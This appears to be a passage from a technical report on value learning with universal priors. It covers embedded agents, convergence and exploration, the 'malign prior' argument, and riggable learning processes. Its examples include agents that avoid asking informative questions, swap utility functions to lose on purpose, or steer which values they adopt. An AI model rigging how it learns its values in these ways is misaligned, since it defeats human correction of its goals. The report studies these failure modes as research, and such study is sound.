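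In general, the odds between two utility functions are no easier to compute than the predictions of the rescaled M. Suppose we leave actions aside and treat each environment as a program that prints bits. For any *n*, we can choose an η that makes the doctor's function true if the *n*th bit is 1 and the banker's true if it is 0. After the first *n* − 1 bits, x, the odds of doctor against banker are M(x1)/M(x0). A program that computed the odds for every such η would therefore compute the predictions of the rescaled M, which succeed on every computable sequence. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can do this, so no such program exists.

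All of this follows from standard results, but its implications for the agent's actions are less certain. Leike and Hutter's theorem on near-optimal actions covers discounted rewards between 0 and 1. Dewey's score contains the agent's own future posterior, which a program generally can't approximate from below, so neither that theorem nor Wyeth and Hutter's result on the Choquet value applies directly. An informal argument suggests that a near-best policy is probably still limit-computable if the candidates share a bound and discount the distant future at a known rate, because a halting oracle would then be enough to estimate every term.

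### When the agent is part of the world

So far, this report has treated the agent as separate from the environment it is learning about. Real agents run on hardware inside their environments, and people and machines respond to predictions of what the agent will do. An accurate hypothesis about the environment may therefore have to describe the agent too.

A universal prior over lower semicomputable environments may leave out the true environment. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, and in general neither is a world that contains a second AIXI. The prior gives such a world no weight, so dominance fails and the convergence theorems don't apply. Computable agents have the same problem. Suppose an agent considers every program that needs at most a second per observation, and simulates them all in turn. This takes the agent far more than a second, so the programs it considers don't include a world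 with another agent like it.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's predictions change, and its best policy may change too. That new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there may change the first agent's policy, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it. Game theorists call this property a "grain of truth".

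The problem matters for an agent learning a user's wishes. If the user expects the agent to misread her instructions, she may word them differently, and a correct hypothesis about her must then include her model of the agent. An agent with no such hypothesis will come to favour whichever wrong one predicts her best, much as the student who left teaching off her list grew confident in banking or medicine. The value specification may then assign the wrong utility function to that hypothesis.

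Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, provide one way around this problem. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is false. To avoid this contradiction, the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. Here it says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

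Agents with access to such an oracle can use a hypothesis class that includes worlds containing agents like themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a search procedure that settles on a reflective oracle in the limit, for programs with any finite set of possible outputs.

Meulemans and colleagues go further by dropping the division between agent and environment. Their hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent must also predict its own behaviour. They also construct a second kind of oracle, which the universes in the universal mixture can query about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that such an oracle exists and that the mixture's predictions converge in every universe in the class, including those with suitable agents that use the same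 mixture.

When a program might never answer, a reflective oracle has to assign that probability to 0 or 1, and it may do so arbitrarily. The newer oracle discards it, as Solomonoff's prior does, but requires all agents to share one prior and limits how often a program can consult the oracle per bit of output. Exact planning can require infinitely many consultations, so these agents only approximate the best plan, looking further ahead and estimating more precisely as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps an agent looks ahead, there are a universal machine and a computable environment in which it never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though the true universe is in its class.

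An agent that knows its policy learns nothing from its own actions, but one that is uncertain about its policy and has to predict its actions can learn from them about itself and about anyone who resembles it. If it sees itself cooperate, for example, it should think a copy of it is more likely to cooperate.

These results show that an agent can consistently have beliefs about a world that contains it, but they don't provide a program that has such beliefs. The value specification is also as hard to write as before, and it now has to pick out the true utility function in universes that include the agent's own reasoning.

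### Approximations

The obvious approximation is to run every program up to some length for a limited time and add up the weights of those that reproduce the data. A computer could try all of the roughly two billion bit strings of up to 30 bits. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 80,000 years to run them all for one step each.

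The prior can also give slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. This may be reasonable for predicting data, but it is an odd way to weigh hypotheses about someone's values. Suppose one candidate utility function simulates what a person would endorse after a year of calm reflection, while another reads the figure on her payslip. If the first takes a trillion times as long to run, the prior penalizes it by about 40 extra bits, for a reason that has nothing to do with what she values.

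With any fixed limits, the approximation is a computable predictor, so it fails on its own diagonal sequence. Running it for longer as more data arrive doesn't avoid this because, as Sterkenburg points out, the user still has to decide when to stop calculating and issue a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is again a computable predictor, and if no program can make it, the procedure can't be computed.

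He also doubts that it is informative to describe a method as "approximating Solomonoff induction". For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program that contributes anything within the limits. So every method, even a very bad one, approximates some universal prior.

His objection applies especially to Wan and Mei (2025), who argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. They turn a trained model into a family of programs. Each program contains a compressed version of a text, which the model can unpack, and a random seed for generating what comes next. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the compressed version and the greater the programs' total weight. That total is at most M(x), because these are only some of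 the programs that print the text.

That much is sound, but a lower bound can rise and still stay far below the quantity it bounds. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a million bits that look random, and a language model can do no better than 1/2 on each of them. The family then gives the text a probability of no more than about 2^(−1,000,000), while M gives it at least 2^(−1,000). Wan and Mei also build the model's trained weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to program length. This is the freedom that Sterkenburg complains about. In their experiments, Wan and Mei found that a language model classifies texts better when the worked examples in its prompt are ones it was unsure about. This is useful, but one could expect it without any theory of universal induction.

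Sterkenburg is similarly cautious about a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues. The study found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly. He thinks we can learn something from this about the assumptions built into such networks, but sees no reason to treat the algorithm's measure of simplicity as a substitute for Solomonoff's.

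Singular learning theory gives a more careful connection. It studies statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are the standard example. The theory measures a model's effective complexity with a "learning coefficient" λ, which is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model and can be much smaller in a singular one. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* proves that if a computable Bayesian model meets certain conditions, M's total log loss on *n* independent observations exceeds that of the model's best parameters by at most about λ log *n*, plus terms that matter less as *n* grows.

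The proof constructs one machine that picks a parameter setting at random, specifying it more finely as the data accumulate, and samples each observation from the model. The probability it assigns to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's, and M dominates the machine. With natural logarithms, the λ log *n* term for a million observations is about 690 if λ is 50 and about 140 if λ is 10. So a geometric notion of simplicity appears in a bound on Solomonoff's prior. But the bound is one-sided, so M may predict far better than the model. The theorem also concerns exact Bayesian averaging over parameters, which ordinary training doesn't do.

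### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard replies to critics of Solomonoff induction don't work together. The first is that even if the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, the predictions of different universal priors converge with enough data. The second is that although no one can compute these priors, one can compute approximations.

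The first answer relies on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they give probability zero to the same events, which is why they converge. Computable approximations need not do so. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequence may differ between two approximations. According to a theorem that Neth takes from Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives zero, it must also give positive probability to the two becoming polarised, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement.

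Two simple predictors show how this happens. The first assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis that the bits come from a fair coin. The second assigns probability 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to "every bit is 0". After ten 0s, the second predictor's probability that there will never be a 1 is 99.9%, and it rises with each further 0, while the first predictor's stays at zero.

Accepting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would mean ruling out some computable pattern from the start, which is the kind of assumption a universal prior was meant to avoid.

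A referee suggested to Neth that an agent's real probabilities could be the incomputable ones, and that the agent uses approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make an incomputable prior the agent's own. This seems right for a machine, because if all its behaviour fits the approximation, nothing about it shows that it has one universal prior rather than another.

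How often the dilemma causes trouble probably depends on where the data come from. Producing a predictor's diagonal sequence requires calculating the predictor's probabilities and then choosing the less probable outcome. Weather data are unlikely to arise this way, but an opponent with a copy of the agent's program could easily generate such a sequence. Two value-learning machines could serve the same person, share a value specification and see all the same evidence, yet never agree about what she wants, because they approximate the universal prior in different ways.

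## When does the estimate converge on the true utility function?

As an agent learns its utility function, its predictions may become accurate, its beliefs about the function may stop changing, and those beliefs may settle on the true function. The main guarantees for Solomonoff induction concern only predictions. Sterkenburg uses "Bayesian consistency" to mean that a mixture's predictions converge to those of the true hypothesis. Statisticians often use "consistency" to mean that a learner's probability for the true hypothesis approaches one, which convergence of predictions does not guarantee.

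Suppose the child who asks her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor knows that they say "doctor" to every child. She predicts their answers perfectly from the start, but learns nothing from them about her own utility function. If she began by giving the doctor's utility function a probability of 0.6, she still gives it 0.6 after asking a thousand times. Her beliefs are stable, but if the banker's function is the true one, she still gives the wrong function the higher probability.

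### Why beliefs settle

A Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis today equals the probability she expects, on average, to have tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between two fixed numbers converges with probability one.

A betting argument shows why. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the doctor's utility function is the true one. The student's fair price for the ticket is then her probability for that function. She buys a ticket when her probability is 0.3 or less, sells it when her probability has risen to 0.7 or more, and then waits for the next chance to buy. Each completed round earns her at least 0.4, and she can lose at most 0.3, on a last ticket that she never gets to sell. Since she always trades at her own fair price, her expected profit is zero. So 0.4 times the expected number of rounds can't exceed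 0.3, and she should expect at most 0.75 rounds, however long she lives. The same reasoning works for any other pair of prices, so she is certain that her probability will not swing back and forth between any two values forever.

The agent's expectation that her beliefs will settle doesn't guarantee that they will, but Leike uses dominance to show that they do if the true hypothesis is among those she considers. If the mixture gives probability zero to her beliefs swinging forever, so does every hypothesis in it, including the true one. Her beliefs therefore settle with probability one.

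Her best guess may still keep changing. Leike notes that a learner who always adopts the hypothesis that best combines simplicity and fit may switch hypotheses infinitely often. For example, two hypotheses could both approach a probability of 0.4 and keep overtaking each other by smaller and smaller margins.

A theorem of Paul Lévy's implies that, as the history grows, the probability of *U* approaches the probability the agent would give *U* if it had seen the entire infinite history. This limit is one or zero only if the infinite history determines whether *U* is the true function. In the earlier example where the odds stayed at 8 to 1, the limit is 89%, so the agent never learns whether *U* is the true function.

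The true hypothesis's weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. The weight equals that starting value divided by the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the true hypothesis's probability for the same data. When the true hypothesis generates the data, this ratio averages at most one, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. The weight therefore has at most that chance of ever falling to a thousandth of its starting value. This guarantee is weak if the starting value was 2^(−1,000).

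### What it takes to settle on the truth

The agent's probability for the true function can approach one only if its prior gives that function positive weight and it has a correct account of how the function produces evidence. Otherwise, its beliefs may not even settle. Suppose the student considers two utility functions, one under which a day in her job satisfies her with probability 0.7 and another under which the probability is 0.3. The true function is a third one, under which the probability is 0.5. Each good day multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 function by 7/3, and each bad day divides them by the same number. Her confidence therefore depends on the number of good days minus the number of bad days, which follows a fair random walk and eventually reaches every level in both directions. Whenever good days lead by six, she is over 99% sure of the 0.7 function, and whenever they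 trail by six, she is over 99% sure of the other. She moves between these convictions forever, although she gave that a probability of zero.

The true function must also be identifiable, meaning that some possible evidence would distinguish it from the alternatives. Behaviour alone cannot rule out the degenerate planner-reward pairs, because they fit any behaviour. Similarly, no evidence can distinguish two functions that disagree only about what happens to the student's grandchildren after her death, if nothing she does or feels depends on the difference.

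Even when such evidence is possible, the agent has to receive enough of it. Suppose a new job satisfies the student with probability 0.5 each day if the banker's function is true. If the doctor's function is true, the probability is 0.8 on the first day, 0.65 on the second and 0.575 on the third, with the excess over 0.5 halving each day as she gets used to the work. Even if she lived forever and felt satisfied every day, the odds in favour of the doctor's function would rise by a factor of less than 2.8. If they began at 1 to 8, they would never become even, though trying another job for a while might have settled the question.

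The true utility function also has to stay fixed. Suppose the student's tastes follow the doctor's function for 100 days, the banker's for the next 200, the doctor's for the next 400, and so on, and each day gives equally strong evidence for whichever function then describes her. For a learner who assumes a fixed function, the total evidence favors the doctor's function by 100 days' worth at the end of the first period, then the banker's by 100, the doctor's by 300 and the banker's by 500. These swings keep growing, so the estimate never converges.

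If all four conditions hold, the infinite history determines the utility function, and by Lévy's theorem the probability of the true function approaches one. A universal prior helps satisfy only one of them, that the true function has positive prior weight. The other three depend on the value specification, the agent's life and its values.

### Options the agent never tries

Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the truth if the true environment is in the agent's mixture. There is no such guarantee for policies the agent doesn't follow, because its actions partly determine what evidence it sees.

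Suppose banking is worth 5 a year to the student under either utility function. Medicine is worth 10 a year if the doctor's function is true and 0 if it isn't, and she gives that function a probability of 0.1. One year in medicine would tell her which function is hers, after which she could return to the bank. Over a career of *N* years, banking is worth 5*N*, while trying medicine first is worth

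0.1 × 10*N* + 0.9 × 5(*N* − 1) = 5.5*N* − 4.5.

This is more than 5*N* if she has more than nine years left, so she should try medicine if she has 40. If she has eight, she should stay at the bank, and she will retire still giving the doctor's function a probability of 0.1. If she thinks the bank would never take her back, trying medicine is worth only 0.1 × 10*N*, or *N*, and she won't try it however long her career is. She may still predict her days at the bank perfectly.

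The choice of universal machine can create this kind of trap. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that keeps AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, following almost any computable policy, such as going to the bank every day. The construction pairs each environment with a partner that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It then shifts the prior so that each partner has at least 99 times the weight of the original. While the agent follows the policy, both environments give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them never change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects an average reward of at most 0.01 from leaving, so it stays as long as it expects more than that from the policy.

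This prior is still universal, since it gives every environment in the class some weight. A similar construction for values pairs each candidate utility function with a partner that agrees with it on every history spent at the bank and assigns zero to all other histories. An agent with most of its weight on the partners never leaves the bank, because it believes any other history is probably worth zero.

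Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each step. Every program on the new machine begins with one extra bit per step, which determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at that step. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so each action is equally likely to take effect whatever the agent does. Every policy then looks equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer an informative action to an uninformative one.

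The invariance theorem limits the effect of a bad machine on prediction to a fixed number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter's examples show that AIXI has no comparable limit, and that its prior can bias its behaviour forever. They also show that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure AIXI was supposed to maximise, which is the average reward across computable environments under a universal prior.

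Laurent Orseau proved a result that covers every universal prior, not just those based on these machines, which might seem perverse. Leike's version goes roughly as follows. An environment gives a reward of 1/2 at each step for a familiar action, while exploring means a long stretch without reward. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often. Its value estimates for its own policy become accurate, so it would eventually know at the start of each exploration that it was about to get almost no reward. But it gives this environment some fixed positive weight, and that alone would let it expect more from the familiar action. So at some point it stops exploring for good. A second environment is identical up to that point, but exploring afterward leads to a reward of 1 forever. There, the agent never discovers the change and gets half the reward it could have had. Orseau calls this the "good enough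 effect".

### What exploration restores

Researchers have repaired this by making agents explore more than they would if they only maximised expected reward. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter studied agents that maximise expected information about their environment instead of reward. Such agents learn to predict the results of actions they don't take. Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more than a threshold amount of information, and otherwise maximises reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time. If the agent's planning horizon grows slowly enough, its average shortfall from the best policy also goes to zero.

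Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is simpler. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, updates, and picks again. A student who applied this method to her values would act on the doctor's utility function in about one draw out of ten, and would soon learn whether she liked it. Leike proves that the expected shortfall of Thompson sampling goes to zero for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The agent may still make bad choices infinitely often, but they become less probable over time.

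Exploration can lose a lot of reward. In an example of Leike's, one slot machine always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others always pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, a Bayesian who stays with the 0.99 machine earns only 1 less than the best machine would pay. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one, and so loses about 50. Some experiments are also irreversible. A person who samples her values at random might try an addictive drug because she gives a small probability to a utility function that favours it.

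These theorems also assume that the agent sees its rewards. If it has to infer its utility function from other evidence, exploring helps only where the candidate utility functions predict different observations. But once all the remaining candidates have the same optimal policy, the agent can act optimally without knowing which one is true.

### How long it takes

Suppose the true hypothesis, which combines a utility function with an account of the evidence, has a program of *K* bits and so a prior weight of about 2^(−*K*). Its rivals have a total weight of at most one. The true hypothesis will have reached 99% confidence once the data favour it over every rival by *K* + log₂ 99, or about *K* + 6.6, bits. If each observation provides *r* bits on average against the closest rival, this takes about (*K* + 6.6)/*r* observations.

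The new job in the earlier example provides about 0.007 bits of evidence a day. At that rate, a 100-bit hypothesis needs about 15,000 days of evidence, or more than 40 years, so a question that is answerable in principle could remain unsettled for someone's whole career.

Under a universal prior, however, *r* has no minimum, because some rival hypotheses are arbitrarily close to the truth. Others agree with the true hypothesis until some remote but easily described day. Under one such rival, for example, the student's work stops satisfying her on day 10^100. This rival may take only a few dozen extra bits to describe, and no evidence before that day counts against it. The remaining doubt can therefore disappear as slowly as the last errors in M's predictions.

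If such a rival takes a few dozen extra bits to specify, its probability is perhaps one in a billion, which matters only if the stakes are enormous. A more practical problem is that nobody can say in advance when the agent will have learned well enough. Leike thinks that, for a class this large, it is probably impossible to guarantee that an agent will be close to optimal with high probability after a stated number of steps.

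### Short hypotheses that mislead

Early on, a universal prior's predictions depend heavily on which wrong hypotheses are short. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of these hypotheses would contain beings who mislead the predictor on purpose, making the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents the argument in detail. A very short program can specify simple laws of physics, as Conway's Game of Life does for a grid of cells. Intelligent beings may arise in some of these simulated worlds and realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their world output an exact copy of someone's data up to a critical moment, followed by a false continuation that serves their goals.

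The hypothesis with the shorter program starts out more probable. The correct hypothesis has to specify our physics and pick out one camera in our universe. The misleading one has to specify some other physics and a place where the inhabitants write their output. The inhabitants find data worth copying, so the program doesn't have to specify where those data come from. If the correct hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the misleading one 980, the misleading one starts out about a million times more probable and keeps this lead until it makes a false prediction.

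The regret bound still holds, so the misleading hypothesis can't cause errors forever. But it could cause one just when someone makes an irreversible decision.

Readers disagree about the argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* reports that the argument never made sense to the post's author, despite years of discussion. Another reply is that the inhabitants would spend a lot of effort for a small influence over other people's beliefs, and would have to compete for it with the inhabitants of other simulated worlds. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a more basic objection: if weighing the evidence properly under the universal prior implies that the agent may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, so it is wrong to call this an attack. The post's author once found this objection convincing but has since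 moved somewhat towards Christiano's view. The objection assumes that the prior's weights are right, but those weights depend on the choice of machine, and nobody has calculated the program lengths that would settle the matter.

A hypothesis can mislead an agent about its values without ever making a false prediction. For example, it may describe a simulated world whose output matches the agent's data, but to which the value specification assigns the wrong utility function. If this hypothesis is shorter than the correct one, the agent will favour the wrong values forever while predicting everything correctly. This can happen even if no one in the simulated world is trying to deceive the agent.

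A penalty on slow programs, like the one in Schmidhuber's speed prior, would count against hypotheses that simulate whole worlds, but also against utility functions that take a long time to compute.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

Most methods for inferring values from behaviour assume that the person already knows what she wants and chooses fairly well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where she is still learning what she wants. In one example, a film recommender's user tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. The user, or "learner", sees the reward of each action she takes. The "predictor" sees only her actions and guesses her reward function after each one.

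The learner can be modelled as no-regret or Boltzmann. A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as her average shortfall from the best option goes to zero. A Boltzmann learner has a current estimate of each option's reward, and chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). Her estimates approach the true rewards over time, but she still occasionally chooses worse options, more often when they are only slightly worse. The Boltzmann model fixes how the learner turns rewards into actions, which rules out the degenerate planners. The looser no-regret model excludes a learner who persistently fails at her goals, but a reward function that rates every action equally still fits any behaviour, because it gives her zero regret whatever she does.

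The table shows when a predictor's average error can be guaranteed to go to zero. The conditions are the same whether the learner faces one choice repeatedly or moves between different situations.

| What the predictor has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The probability with which a Boltzmann chooser takes each action | Impossible | Open |
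| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

It is easy to predict a no-regret learner's best action by guessing whatever she did last. If she faces the same choice every time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1.

The predictor cannot learn her full reward function from her behaviour. Suppose there are two film genres and she watches a thriller every night. Thrillers might be worth 1 and comedies 0, or both might be worth 1/2, giving her no reason to switch. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case. No guess is close to both reward functions, so the predictor's error stays large on at least one of them however long it observes her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove the impossibility results.

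A Boltzmann learner reveals more because how often she picks the worse option depends on how much worse it is. If β = 1 and she watches thrillers on 73% of nights and comedies on 27%, the predictor can infer that a thriller is worth about 1 more than a comedy, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works even though her early choices reflect mistaken estimates, because those choices make up a shrinking share of the record. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of time, the predictor's grows only slightly faster. The predictor has to know β, the learner has to try every option at least once, and the rewards must add up to a known total, because adding the same constant to all of them would not change her behaviour.

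The positive result for a Boltzmann learner's rewards partly settles the cases the table lists as open, at least when she repeats a single choice. If every estimated reward is within δ of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the best action. The result therefore implies that the average error about her best action goes to zero. A similar argument works for her choice probabilities.

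A better convergence rate has not been proved. The existing bound includes a factor of one divided by the probability of the learner's rarest choice. With β = 10 and two options whose utilities differ by 1, she takes the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, so this factor is about 22,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a bound on the total error in her choice probabilities that grows in proportion to β and to the square root of the product of the number of options and the number of choices. They conjecture a similar bound for learners who move between situations.

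They acknowledge that the Boltzmann model describes human limitations poorly, since it requires the learner eventually to estimate every reward perfectly. They also point out that knowing someone's best action may not help much in a new environment. The same is true when a person tries to learn her own values from her past choices. If she settled early on banking and never tried anything else again, her record may show that banking was the best job available, but she can't use it to choose between medicine and teaching if the bank closes.

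## Can an agent bias what it learns about its values?

An agent that follows Dewey's rule can gain from a false belief about its values, unlike a job applicant who falsely believes that a bank is hiring. The agent scores each future with the utility functions it will find probable at the end of that future. If one candidate function is much easier to satisfy than the others, the agent can raise its score by coming to find that one probable, even if it isn't the true one.

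Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that gives probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that assigns 1 to each cake it bakes and one that assigns 1 to each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which function is right and adopt the answer, which it already knows will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to be able to ask.

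The agent could predict the answer but didn't update its probabilities until it heard it. A Bayesian agent that trusted the source would already have updated, so it would have had nothing to gain by not asking.

### One question, three kinds of learning

Armstrong and colleagues analyse this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. She adopts the answer of the parent she asks. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker utility function gives every history a utility of 10, while the doctor utility function gives every history a utility of 1. Her rule for adopting a function stays the same, but its properties depend on what she expects her parents to say.

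| What she expects | If she asks her mother | If she asks her father | Kind of process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
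| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | Banker for certain | Doctor for certain | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if some value specification η would give the agent the same probabilities as the process does after every history, as in the first row. The agent's actions can then reveal the true function but can't change it.

A process is unriggable if every policy leads, on average, to the same utility function, and riggable otherwise. The average is the sum of the possible utility functions, each multiplied by its probability. In the second row, the average is half the banker's function plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks.

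But no value specification fits the second row. Take the world where the child's mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If she asks her mother and hears "banker", this world is one of two that remain, and she becomes certain of the banker's function, so η must assign that function to both worlds. If she asks her father instead and hears "doctor", this world is again one of two that remain, and η must assign it the doctor's function, but η can't assign both functions to the same world.

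In the third row, she chooses her utility function by choosing whom to ask. She knows both answers in advance, so hearing either one gives her no evidence.

Careful procedures can also be riggable. In a puzzle from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI system can find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, its learning is uninfluenceable, although it may learn the wrong thing. A more careful procedure is to investigate until it is sure which guard is honest, and only then ask. This procedure is riggable because a system that expects an unwelcome answer can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the delay to put pressure on the honest guard.

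### The martingale condition and its limits

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. However the agent acts, its future probabilities for the environments average out to its prior, so

Σ P(*h* | π) × P(*U* | *h*) = Σ *w*(μ) × P(*U* | η, μ),

where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over environments. The policy π doesn't appear on the right.

In an unriggable process, the expected utility function is a martingale. Let Ū(*h*) be the average utility function that the agent expects to end up with after history *h*. All policies give the same average, including those that begin with any particular action *a*. Therefore

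Ū(*h*) = Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) × Ū(*hao*), summed over the possible observations *o*.

The agent may learn a lot from *o*, but no action moves its expected utility function in a direction it can predict. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't affect your belief that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. London and Mohseni similarly require that the value you give an option now equal the value you expect to give it after thinking harder.

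Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that this condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally its utility function rewards a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two utility functions without swapping the sides. The probability that it will end up wanting white to win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps, because it will then want its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

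Armstrong had found the same gap in 2015. He called the martingale condition "conservation of expected ethics" and considered an agent that gives cakes and deaths each a 0.5 probability of being the right thing to make. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. Without further information about which is right, it will make three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asked a reliable source, it would be told that the harder one is right, make one of those, and score 1. It therefore avoids asking, even though the expected probability of each option being right is 0.5 whether it asks or not.

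Armstrong's solution is to require that, given any fact, the agent's actions don't change its expected probabilities. The chess agent violates this stronger condition, because if the coin lands heads, swapping changes the probability of the white function from 1 to 0. The child in the second row also violates it, because given that her parents disagree, she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask. If she could overhear their plans before asking, the process would be riggable even in the ordinary sense. A universal prior on environments doesn't prevent this, because it helps an agent predict what people will say. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the stronger condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

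The rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable has a partial converse. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that has the same expected utility function after every history and therefore the same best policies. For the second row, the counterpart assigns 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor to the world where both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions to the world where they disagree. If her mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, and their functions average to the banker function.

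This is elegant, but I don't think it makes unriggable processes much more reassuring. The new value specification includes a function nobody had proposed, which counts success as a doctor against the child. That specification describes her behaviour correctly, but it doesn't make her parents' answers any better as evidence. In the chess game, the equivalent process requires environments in which the coin would land differently if the agent swapped the functions.

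### Accepting a loss on every function

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every candidate utility function. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", and that asking her mother lowers utility by 1 under either function.

| Whom she asks | Value on the banker's function | Value on the doctor's function | Function she adopts | Her score |
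| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking her father scores 1 higher on both utility functions, but she compares 9 with 1 and asks her mother. This can't happen in an unriggable process, because both choices would lead on average to the same utility function. She couldn't make up for the loss by adopting an easier one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its utility functions so that the agent's best policy accepts a guaranteed loss on all of them in some situation. Relabelling replaces each function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The theorem doesn't imply that every agent with a riggable process accepts such losses on its original functions. Without the extra penalty,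 for instance, the child loses nothing by asking her mother.

Relabelling can be as simple as adding a constant to one of the candidate functions. This is harmless when the agent can't affect their probabilities. But if we add 100 to the doctor's function here, asking her father scores 101, so she asks him instead. The choice of zero point can therefore determine which values an agent adopts when the learning process is riggable.

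### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested agents in a simulated world four squares wide and three high. The agent starts with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 on the banker's function, is directly north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 on the doctor's function, is directly south. Reaching either one ends the episode, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the score on both functions. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and gives each function a probability of 1/2 until then.

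The experimenters trained the agents with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and ran each setup 1,000 times. They compared the "standard" agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose utility function was set by what the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They scored both agents by that function, treating it as the true one.

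| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks its father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
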